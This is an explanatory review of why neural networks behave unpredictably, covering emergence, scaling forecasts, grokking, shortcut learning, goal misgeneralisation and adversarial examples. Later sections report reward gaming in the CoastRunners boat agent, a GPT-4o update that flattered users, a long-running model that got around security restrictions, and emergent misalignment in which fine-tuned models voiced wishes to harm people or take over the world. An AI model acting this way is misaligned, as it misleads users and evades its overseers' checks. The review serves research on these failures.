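In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks that language models failed over a wide range of sizes and then, beyond some size, succeeded at. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the results of the smaller models. GPT-3 models could barely add three-digit numbers until they had 13 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models with about 10 billion weights or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 billion or more did far better.

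Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that the measure often creates the jump. The table illustrates their argument. If a model must get every token of an answer right to score a point, its score behaves like p^20 and seems to rise suddenly. If it loses a point for each wrong token, its score follows the average number of mistakes, which falls steadily from 6 to 0.2. When they rescored GPT-3 models on arithmetic by the number of wrong tokens, they found gradual improvement instead of jumps. Small test sets also make improvement look more sudden. At p = 0.70 a model succeeds about once in 1,250 attempts, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions. With larger test sets, Schaeffer and colleagues found that the small models did have some ability.

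Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that all-or-nothing scoring can hide gradual progress, but they pointed out that jumps also occur on multiple-choice questions, which have only one step. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that multiple-choice accuracy has a threshold too, because a model scores nothing on a question until it gives the right option the highest probability. For example, Marin Community models trained with less than about 10^21 operations stay near chance accuracy, although the probabilities they assign to the answers improve smoothly. The Marin team therefore forecasts the probabilities first, then converts them to accuracy with a curve fitted to other developers' models.

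Calling the jump a mirage goes too far, though. A program with one wrong line may not run at all, so for someone who wants working programs, success on the whole task is the right measure and its sudden rise is real. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden rise can be predictable if someone measures the right quantity in smaller models and that quantity changes smoothly, but either condition can fail.

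### How often task scores follow a law

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, make the best case that they usually hold. They trained models with up to 17 billion weights and fitted the accuracy Q on each of twelve popular tests directly to the computation C:

−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tests, they first rescaled Q so that guessing scores 0. The formula fits the example above well, where the negative log of the success rate is 20 times the loss per step. If the loss per step falls towards zero as a power law, so does −log Q.

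Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much computation. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, with an error of 0.5 points on a test of science questions and 5.6 on school mathematics problems. They found that predicting scores directly was more accurate than first predicting an intermediate quantity such as the loss, because the errors of the two steps compound. However, their fits leave out every run that scored less than 5 points above chance. The formula can therefore be used to predict how an ability will improve once it has begun to show, but it can't be used to predict when a new ability will appear.

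Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reached a much less favourable result. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), the score followed a simple curve as the pre-training loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to extrapolate.

Small differences in method could also change the pattern. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean curve in another, which used different models and a different number of answer choices. In another comparison, the ranking of two collections of training text as preparation for a reading test reversed when the researchers measured the loss on computer code instead of web pages. Lourie and colleagues report that models with the same pre-training loss tend to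 do about equally well on tasks even if their sizes differ, so the loss is informative but not enough on its own to predict task performance.

These two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Krajewski and colleagues used one consistent recipe, chose twelve well-known tests and dropped the runs that scored near chance, which include many of the irregular cases. Lourie and colleagues looked at more tasks under more varied conditions, and they acknowledge that better methods may make such forecasts more reliable. A developer who controls the recipe can probably forecast scores on tests that its smaller models already partly pass.

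*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that uses a model's losses and scores from early in training to forecast its later scores. Its average error over 66 tasks was 1.99%, 44% less than that of the usual fitted curves, but when the researchers used it to rank competing designs by final performance, it got only 76.6% of the comparisons right. A forecast of a model's score on a whole test also doesn't predict which questions it will get right. Krajewski and colleagues recall that OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average success on programming problems from much smaller models, but found individual problems on which larger models did worse even though the average improved smoothly.

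### Abilities that depend on the seed

Nearly all of these curves rest on one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) instead trained each model size with 200 random seeds. They taught small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers and others could not, with few in between.

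Variation between seeds can make a gradual change look sudden. Suppose the share of seeds that succeed is 10%, 40%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes. Someone who trains one model at each size will most likely see two failures followed by two successes, and may conclude that the ability appears at the third size. With another seed, the jump could appear at a different size or be more spread out. In the experiments, the share of successful runs and their average accuracy both rose gradually across the sizes where the most common result jumped.

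The networks did need a minimum depth to handle longer numbers. Single-layer networks never managed them, however wide they were, although they were perfect on the lengths they had trained on. Successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Adding more layers after that mainly changed how likely a run was to succeed.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether all-or-nothing scoring had produced the two groups. They replaced accuracy with the highest loss on any token of the answer, which changes smoothly with the network's probabilities, and the two groups remained. So Schaeffer and colleagues' objection doesn't cover these cases. According to Zhao and colleagues, it didn't cover every earlier case either, since 8% of the most abrupt tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, stayed abrupt under smoother measures.

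Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would take far too much computation, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took copies of a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, gave the last attention layer and output layer of each copy new random weights, and trained the copies further on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 copies scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored roughly 25% or higher. Every copy of a model three times as large reached that level at 10%. The copies' losses on MMLU questions also fell into groups, but their losses on the training text formed a single smooth hump.

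This is a modest ability, since much of the difference between the groups was whether a copy had learned to name one of the options. The result still shows that runs with nearly the same training loss can differ in what they can do, so a forecast for such an ability should give the odds of success as well as the expected score.

A third experiment, on grammar, shows that extra depth can make a single run less predictable. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, using examples that fit both the correct English rule and a simpler rule based on word order. They then tested the networks on sentences where the two rules disagree. With most random seeds, three-layer networks scored around 70%, applying neither rule consistently. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. The deeper networks did better overall and were individually more consistent,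 but a forecast based only on the design would have been further off for the networks that scored 0%.

### When larger models do worse

On some tasks, performance falls as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. Ian McKenzie and colleagues held a public contest to find examples, and in 2023 they described the eleven tasks that won prizes. In one, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. Larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4. In another, the model must end a well-known saying with a different word, and larger models more often gave the usual one. A plausible explanation is that larger models have learned common phrases and facts more firmly, so the prompt is less likely to override them.

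Many of these trends reversed in larger models. Wei and three colleagues tested the eleven tasks on models with up to 540 billion weights, the largest trained with about five times as much computation as any model in the contest. Only four tasks still showed inverse scaling. On six, performance fell at first and then recovered. One possible reason is that such tasks contain an easier task as a distraction. A medium-sized model can do the easier task, but only a larger one can disregard it and do the intended task. Extending the downward trend would have given the wrong forecast for these six, just as extending a flat line can miss an emergent ability.

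Random variation can also produce a dip. In a counting task that Zhao and colleagues studied, average accuracy fell over some range of network sizes because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. In part of that range, making the networks wider lowered performance and making them deeper raised it.

### Grokking

Abilities can also appear suddenly within a single training run. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so 9 + 5 is 2 on a 12-hour dial. One task was division with 97 numbers. The researchers represented each number only as an arbitrary symbol and trained the network on half of all possible questions.

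The network answered the training half of the questions almost perfectly in fewer than 1,000 updates. It showed hardly any ability on the other half until about update 100,000, and became almost perfect on it only near update 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this late generalisation grokking. Most people would have stopped the run long before, since the network seemed to have memorised its examples and to have nothing left to learn. The delay grew quickly with fewer training examples. Weight decay greatly reduced the number of examples the network needed to generalise.

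Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what happens during the delay. They trained a transformer with one layer to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the possible sums, and then read the method it had learned from its weights. The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, the number a becomes the angle w·a, with w = 2πk/113, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the wrap-around happens by itself because a full turn leads back to the start. The network adds the angles by multiplying sines and cosines, as in the school formula

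cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score that depends on

cos(w(a + b − c))

which is largest, at 1, when c is the correct answer. A single value of k would separate the answers badly, because with any one k some wrong answer scores 0.998. The network used five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the best wrong one about 2.6, because an answer that nearly matches at one value of k does poorly at others.

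Once they knew the network's method, Nanda and colleagues could follow its development through training. To measure how well the method worked alone, they computed the loss with only the five waves left in the network's output. To measure how far the network still relied on memory, they computed the loss on the training questions with those waves removed. The network memorised its examples in the first 1,400 updates. From then until about update 9,400 it gradually built up the waves, while its ordinary loss on both the training and the test questions barely moved. Weight decay cleared away the memorised answers only in the next 4,600 updates or so, and the test loss then fell sharply.

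Depth has little to do with this delay, since one layer is enough to produce it. When there are too few examples to rule out memorising, the network memorises them quickly, and weight decay only slowly pushes it towards the method that needs smaller weights. With enough examples, the gap between training and test performance largely disappears. The 14 networks in Lee's experiment that learned their training sums but never generalised may still have been in this delay when training stopped.

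The result supports the view that abrupt changes hide smooth ones, but it offers limited help with forecasting. Nanda and colleagues could choose the right quantities to track only because they had already reverse-engineered the finished network. Someone watching a new training run would not know what to measure, because they would not know which method the network will find.

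## Why the same training data allows many different behaviours

A network that has memorised its training sums and one that has learned to add can have the same training loss. The difference shows only on new questions, and may not show even then if the questions closely resemble the training data. Developers usually test a model on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is not used in training. Many models can do equally well on such a test but behave differently on other kinds of input.

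*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. The paper's simplest example is a standard model of an epidemic, which involves no neural network. Its two unknowns are the rate β at which an infected person passes on the disease and the number of days D that person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, the number of infected people grows at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so only this difference can be worked out from early case counts. The rate is 0.1 if β = 0.2 and D = 10, and also if β = 0.6 and D = 2. But with the first pair of values, the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak, and with the second, only 1.5%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient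 descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

### Identical training, different failures

D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in deep networks by training a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. They tested all 50 on ordinary test images and on deliberately degraded copies. They also tested 30 versions of BiT, a larger network that had first trained on 300 million other images. These versions differed only in the random choices made during fine-tuning.

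| Test images | 50-layer network: mean accuracy | Standard deviation, in points | BiT: mean accuracy | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |

If the 50 results on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best and worst networks should be about 11 points apart, although they are almost equally accurate on ordinary images. A network's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Jordan found a weaker version of this effect with sketches. The larger model did better than the smaller one on every test, but its results on images with altered contrast varied more between runs, partly because the smaller model was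 nearly always wrong on those images and so its results had little room to vary.

The medical case was a network that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it ten times from different random starting values and tested the resulting models on images from a type of camera not used in training. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. The AUC varied more between models on the new camera's 287 images than on the 3,712 images of the standard test. Scores always vary more on a smaller test set, but after allowing for this, the researchers estimated a 0.7% probability that chance would produce so large a difference. Two of the models had nearly the same calibration on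 each of the four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital would see no sign of the problem in the standard test results. The evidence is weaker than in the vision case because there were only ten models.

Language models can differ in the same way. The researchers pre-trained BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to decide which person a pronoun refers to. Accuracy was always between 96.0% and 96.5%. But on sentences that mention a profession, some models relied on gender stereotypes much more than others. Across professions, the correlation between a model's gender bias and the percentage of workers who are women ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

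In all these cases, the data allowed more than one result, and the random numbers determined which one training produced. This can happen in models without depth, too. D'Amour and colleagues also built 1,000 linear models that predict pressure in the eye from a person's genes. Many genetic variants usually occur together, so each model used a different selection of variants to represent the same groups of variants. The models performed similarly on British participants, but their performance varied much more on participants the study classed as non-British. The models' rankings on the two sets of participants were only weakly correlated (0.135).

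### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

Training data can also favour the wrong solution. A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the correct answer in the training data but does not reliably predict it elsewhere. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied a shortcut in 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. At Mount Sinai Hospital, 34.2% of the X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at Indiana University's hospitals.

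A network trained on X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH reached an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH's. The combined figure is higher because in about 73% of random pairs of one sick and one healthy patient from the two collections, the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one is from the NIH. Recognising the hospital is enough to rank these pairs correctly. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. On X-rays from Indiana, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUC fell to 0.815.

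A network trained to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from correctly identified 99.95% of the NIH's X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's, partly from details such as the labels that mark the left or right side of the body. To test whether the pneumonia network used the same information, Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, in which 5% overall had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on new patients from the original hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the rate of the other, the network did better on those two hospitals but not in Indiana. Only the link between hospital and disease had changed, so this is good evidence that the network used that link.

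The unexpected behaviour here came from the data. Training with another random seed would probably not have prevented it, because recognising the hospital improved the score that training optimises. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish such failures from underspecification because, when the data favour a shortcut, identically trained models should have the same fault.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that recent networks for detecting COVID-19 in X-rays relied on confounding details and failed at new hospitals. They blamed how researchers had collected the training images. They also warned that a good result on outside data does not prove that a model relies on signs of the disease, because the same shortcut may work there too. According to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, shortcut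 learning is not limited to particular network designs. Collecting less biased data can fix it, but simply adding more data may not.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In reinforcement learning, the network, called an agent, chooses actions in an environment, so a difference that training did not test can lead it to pursue a different goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must avoid enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward is 10 points for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The levels differed in every other respect, so the agent could not succeed by memorising a route.

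The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In a new setting, an agent keeps its abilities but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for in training. Moving right and fetching the coin had earned the same reward on every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between them.

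A success rate alone can hide this. In a later repetition, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent reached the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% reached by a baseline agent. The trained agent often ran into the coin by accident, and when it didn't, it went straight past.

Langosco and colleagues also examined which goal the agent had learned. Their method trains an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic gave its highest estimates when the character stood at the end wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the actor had learned to reach the wall, it should have stopped there, but in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it passed through and kept going right. The actor and critic had therefore learned different substitutes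 for the coin, even though they were trained together on the same levels.

The agent behaved this way with every seed they tried, unlike the retina models, whose behaviour on the new camera depended on the seed. Both goals fit the training data, and the network and its training method consistently favoured the one that was easier to learn. Someone who has seen one such agent can therefore predict the next quite well, but nobody could have predicted the preference from the training levels. In another test, they trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it followed colour instead of shape, although the reward had not favoured either.

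More varied training levels largely solved the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the levels greatly improved the results. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere too. The problem was harder to fix in the maze, where the agent kept using location as a guide until the upper-right region containing the goal was quite large.

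### The boat that went in circles

CoinRun is easy to confuse with an older case that had a different cause. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The developers wanted it to finish the race but rewarded it with the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never completed the course, yet it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

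Circling the lagoon scored very well under the original reward, so the boat agent did exactly what its training rewarded, whereas the CoinRun agent scores nothing for running past a coin. More varied race courses would not have fixed the boat's behaviour if each course had such a lagoon. CoinRun did not need a better reward, because its reward already described what the designers wanted.

DeepMind (2020) explains the boat's behaviour as a side effect of reward shaping, which means giving an agent extra rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. These rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are potential-based. A potential-based reward depends on progress. It adds to the score for moving forward and subtracts the same amount for moving back, so going round in a circle adds nothing overall. The surprise in CoastRunners came from the objective, and anyone who calculated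 the score for circling could have predicted it without knowing anything about the network.

### Small changes that add up

In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that a network can also fail on an image that looks the same as one it labels correctly. They used an optimisation method to search for a very small change to the pixels that would produce a wrong label. On ImageNet, people could not tell the altered images from the originals. These altered images, the adversarial examples mentioned earlier, often misled other networks too, including ones with a different design or different training images.

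Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued the opposite, that networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. They based a fast method of attack on this idea, the gradient-sign method:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇_x Loss)

Here ∇_x Loss lists the rate at which the loss changes with each input number, and the sign function keeps only whether each rate is positive or negative. Every pixel therefore changes by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. Backpropagation computes these rates if the backward pass continues one step further, from the first layer to the input. In the three-layer chain, the loss changes with the first layer's output at a rate of −4.5, so it changes with the input at a rate of −4.5 × 0.5 = −2.25.

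A linear classifier shows why the method works. Suppose it looks at 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either 0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results. An image of a 7 gets a score of 2, which the usual S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) converts to a probability of 88% that it is a 7. The table shows what happens when every pixel changes by 0.05:

| Change to the pixels | Change in the score | Probability of a 7 |
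|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 88% |
| 0.05 up or down at random | typically 0.14 either way | 87% to 89% |
| 0.05 in the direction that lowers the score | −3.92 | 13% |

In the last row, all 784 small changes push the score the same way, and 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92. In general, the score changes by ε · m · n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average size of a weight. Random changes mostly cancel, and their typical sum grows only with the square root of n, so a classifier can withstand ordinary noise and still be easy to fool on purpose. For 784 pixels, the worst change moves the score 28 times as far as a typical random one. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 numbers, it moves the score 388 times as far.

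Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on a real linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. With ε = 0.25, its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. Changes of that size are visible, but people can still read the digits. Adversarial examples do not require depth. On the full ten-digit task, the attack fooled a classifier without hidden layers 99.9% of the time and a network with hidden layers 89.4% of the time.

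Hidden layers also make a defence possible. A network with a hidden layer can give a constant output around each training image and still separate the classes, which a linear classifier cannot do, but ordinary training does not require it to. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data, a method called adversarial training, and reduced a hidden-layer network's error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error rate between 86% and 91%, as expected from the second row of the table.

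It is less certain that deep networks fail because they are nearly linear. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, proved that this explanation holds for networks with random weights and a fixed number of layers. In such a network, a step along the gradient that is tiny compared with the input very probably reverses the sign of the output. But *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that trained networks bend more often in the gradient-sign direction than in a random direction. An image and its adversarial version did not usually lie on the same straight piece of the function. This refutes the strict form of the explanation. A looser form may still hold, because the gradient can point the right way over a short distance even if the function bends.

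### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Linearity explains how small changes can have a large effect, but not why one altered image misleads many separately trained networks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that some patterns in the data really do predict the label, but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. They call a pattern useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after the worst permitted change to the image. Training to maximise accuracy does not distinguish between robust and non-robust patterns, so a network learns both.

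Their main experiment tested whether the non-robust patterns carry real information:

1. They took each training image in CIFAR-10 and picked one of the ten classes at random as a target, so a picture of a dog might get the target "cat".
2. They altered the image slightly until an ordinary trained network labelled it as the target class. To a person it still looked like a dog.
3. They relabelled the image with the target class, "cat" in this example.
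4. They trained a new network on these images, nearly all of which look mislabelled to a person, and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

The new network labelled 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. So the alterations, which people can hardly see, contained enough information about cats to help the network recognise unaltered images of cats.

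Because the alterations might also have made some visible features slightly more like the target class, Ilyas and colleagues ran a harder version in which the target depended on the original class. For example, every dog image was altered and relabelled "cat", so a network that relied on visible features would call real dogs cats. Accuracy was still 43.7%, so the hidden patterns must have outweighed the visible ones in many images. These patterns also explain why adversarial examples transfer from one network to another, since networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar patterns. Network designs that learned more from the relabelled images were easier to fool with examples made for the original network.

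On this account, the surprising behaviour comes from the data together with an objective that rewards any predictive pattern, whether or not people can see it. Ilyas and colleagues do not claim that this explains every case. They cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial examples that do not transfer to other networks and do not teach a new network anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples adversarial bugs and treats them as blind spots of one particular set of weights, which would make the network the cause. People can also recognise some of the patterns. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) averaged the alterations computed from many networks and found recognisable shapes, such as the outline of a frog.

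### Whether depth makes it worse

Repeated layers can amplify small differences, as the tent function does, so one might expect deeper networks to be much easier to fool. Theory gives no such simple answer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, derived upper limits on how much a small random change to the input alters the output of a fully connected ReLU network in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move. If each starting weight has a variance of 1/n, where n is the width, the limit includes the factor

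(1/√2)^(L−2)

which is 1/16 for 10 layers, so depth makes the network less sensitive. With the standard variance of 2/n this factor disappears, and the limit grows with depth unless the network is very wide. This agrees with the earlier result for random layers, which shrink squared distances by half in the first case and preserve them on average in the second. Zhu and colleagues studied average changes, though, and an attacker looks for the worst one. Extreme depth can even rule out adversarial examples in networks with random weights, because Bartlett and colleagues proved that a deep enough one gives nearly the same output for every input. Such a network is robust but useless.

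Measurements on trained networks suggest that depth has a modest effect. *Chaos Theory and Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that a residual network with 152 layers was only marginally more susceptible than one with 18, whereas exponential growth with depth would have made the difference enormous. Trained networks were also far more sensitive than networks with random weights, but their inputs carried more information, so training may not be the only cause. The paper nevertheless concludes that extra layers increase vulnerability faster than accuracy. By contrast, *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) cites studies of image networks in which greater depth, greater width and more pre-training data all improved robustness. The effect of depth evidently depends on how a network is designed and trained, so the number of layers alone is a poor guide to how easily it can be fooled.

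Adversarial examples remained an unsolved problem for image classifiers more than a decade after their discovery. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that the best network at the time classified only 71% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a standard attack that could change every pixel slightly. Its scaling laws predict that accuracy under attack would level off near 90%, even with much more data and computation. People also scored about 90% on the attacked images, because roughly one in ten had changed so much that its original label no longer fitted. These mislabelled images would therefore account for some of the errors that networks still made at that level.

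Evidence up to 2025 was mixed on whether scale makes language models more robust. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* describes the overall effect as unresolved. It cites work from 2025 in which models became reliably more robust when they used more computation to answer, and a study from 2024 in which scale made some problems worse. Attackers can also use more computation, so a larger model is safer in practice only if its resistance grows faster than the strength of the attacks.

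## Narrow training that changes a language model's behaviour elsewhere

An image classifier or a game-playing agent behaves unexpectedly on inputs that its training data did not cover. A language model can also change its answers to prompts it used to handle well after further training on something else. All of its behaviours share one set of weights, so an update that improves its answers about cars also changes the weights it uses to write poems and give medical advice. For a small training step, the neural tangent kernel measures how much training on one input changes the model's output on another.

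A model with two weights and no hidden layers is enough to show this. Suppose its score for using the word "goblin" is

w_1 · a + w_2 · b

where a is 1 for every prompt, and b is 1 if the prompt asks for a playful personality and 0 if it doesn't. Both weights start at 0. If training uses only playful prompts and raises their score to 2, the two weights receive equal gradients and both end at 1. The score on ordinary prompts is then 1, although training never included one. If training also uses ordinary prompts and holds their score at 0, w_1 ends at 0 and w_2 at 2, and the habit stays with the playful prompts. How far a change spreads therefore depends on what the prompts have in common and on whether the training data restrain it elsewhere.

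### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case of this kind in ChatGPT, a widely used product. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody found this especially alarming.

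The creatures became even more common with GPT-5.4. A second analysis showed that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities, which was instructed to use language playfully. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so mentions per response were about 78 times as frequent as in the rest of ChatGPT's output.

The instructions explained only part of the difference. OpenAI had also taught the personality through reinforcement learning, with a reward for answers in the right style. In 76.2% of the datasets the company audited, this reward unintentionally favoured answers with creature words over answers to the same task without them.

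The reward applied only when the prompt included the Nerdy instructions. Yet as training went on, creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers to prompts without those instructions. This suggests that the habit spread almost completely. A rare word's probability is roughly proportional to e^score, so adding 1 to its score multiplies the probability by about 2.7, however rare the word is. If mentions followed these probabilities, training on Nerdy prompts raised the score on other prompts almost as much as on the Nerdy ones, whereas in the two-weight model it rose half as much.

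The habit then entered the training data. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for fine-tuning, so rewarded answers that mentioned goblins could teach the model to mention them more often. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4, although it never had the Nerdy personality. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in its coding tool, Codex, not to mention such creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession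 after OpenAI tried to make it*.

All of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which doesn't report training a second copy of the model without the reward, the most direct test of its explanation. The audit and the parallel rise still make the explanation convincing, but they can't show how much of the habit came from the reward and how much from reused answers. Anyone who had compared the reward for answers with and without "goblin" could have predicted the direction of the change, but they would have had to know to check that word out of many thousands. The case gives no evidence about depth, because successive GPT models differ in far more than their number of layers.

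### Flattery and the disclosures of 2026

Earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days and said it had given too much weight to short-term user feedback. People often approve of answers that agree with them, so rewarding their approval helped teach the model to agree, much as points taught the boat to circle.

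The causes of some later incidents are less clear. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use inside the company, it got around security restrictions in ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and began to monitor whole sequences of actions before it restored limited access. It found that its models retained instructions less well during long tasks, and that training them to retain instructions kept them behaving as intended for longer. ABC News' *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior and vows to track it* (2026) reports that in September the company disclosed six more cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, found during training or evaluation, and a new procedure for investigating and publishing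 such cases.

Some failures are discovered only when many people use a model. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, found that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain breaches of OpenAI's rules for its models. Such findings do not establish that the effects of narrow training spread to other prompts, which would require experiments in which researchers control the training data.

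### Insecure code and harmful answers

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, as expected. But it also sometimes expressed a willingness to harm people or a wish to take over the world when answering unrelated questions, though the training data contained nothing of the kind. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

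How often the model gave misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the best-known figure, 20% of answers, comes from eight questions that the original researchers chose because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is a better measure of how far the change had spread.

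According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the training data presented as educational. Both controls help identify the cause, but the second is more informative because it suggests that insecure code alone is not enough, and that it matters whether the model appears to be giving bad code to someone who wanted good code.

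Fine-tuning on data other than code can also cause broad misalignment. For OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Wrong answers in any field led to broad misalignment, while correct ones did not, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obvious ones. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a model trained on bad car advice that, when asked for quick ways to make money, first suggested robbing a bank. A version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests changed in much the same way, so the effect does not depend on prior safety training.

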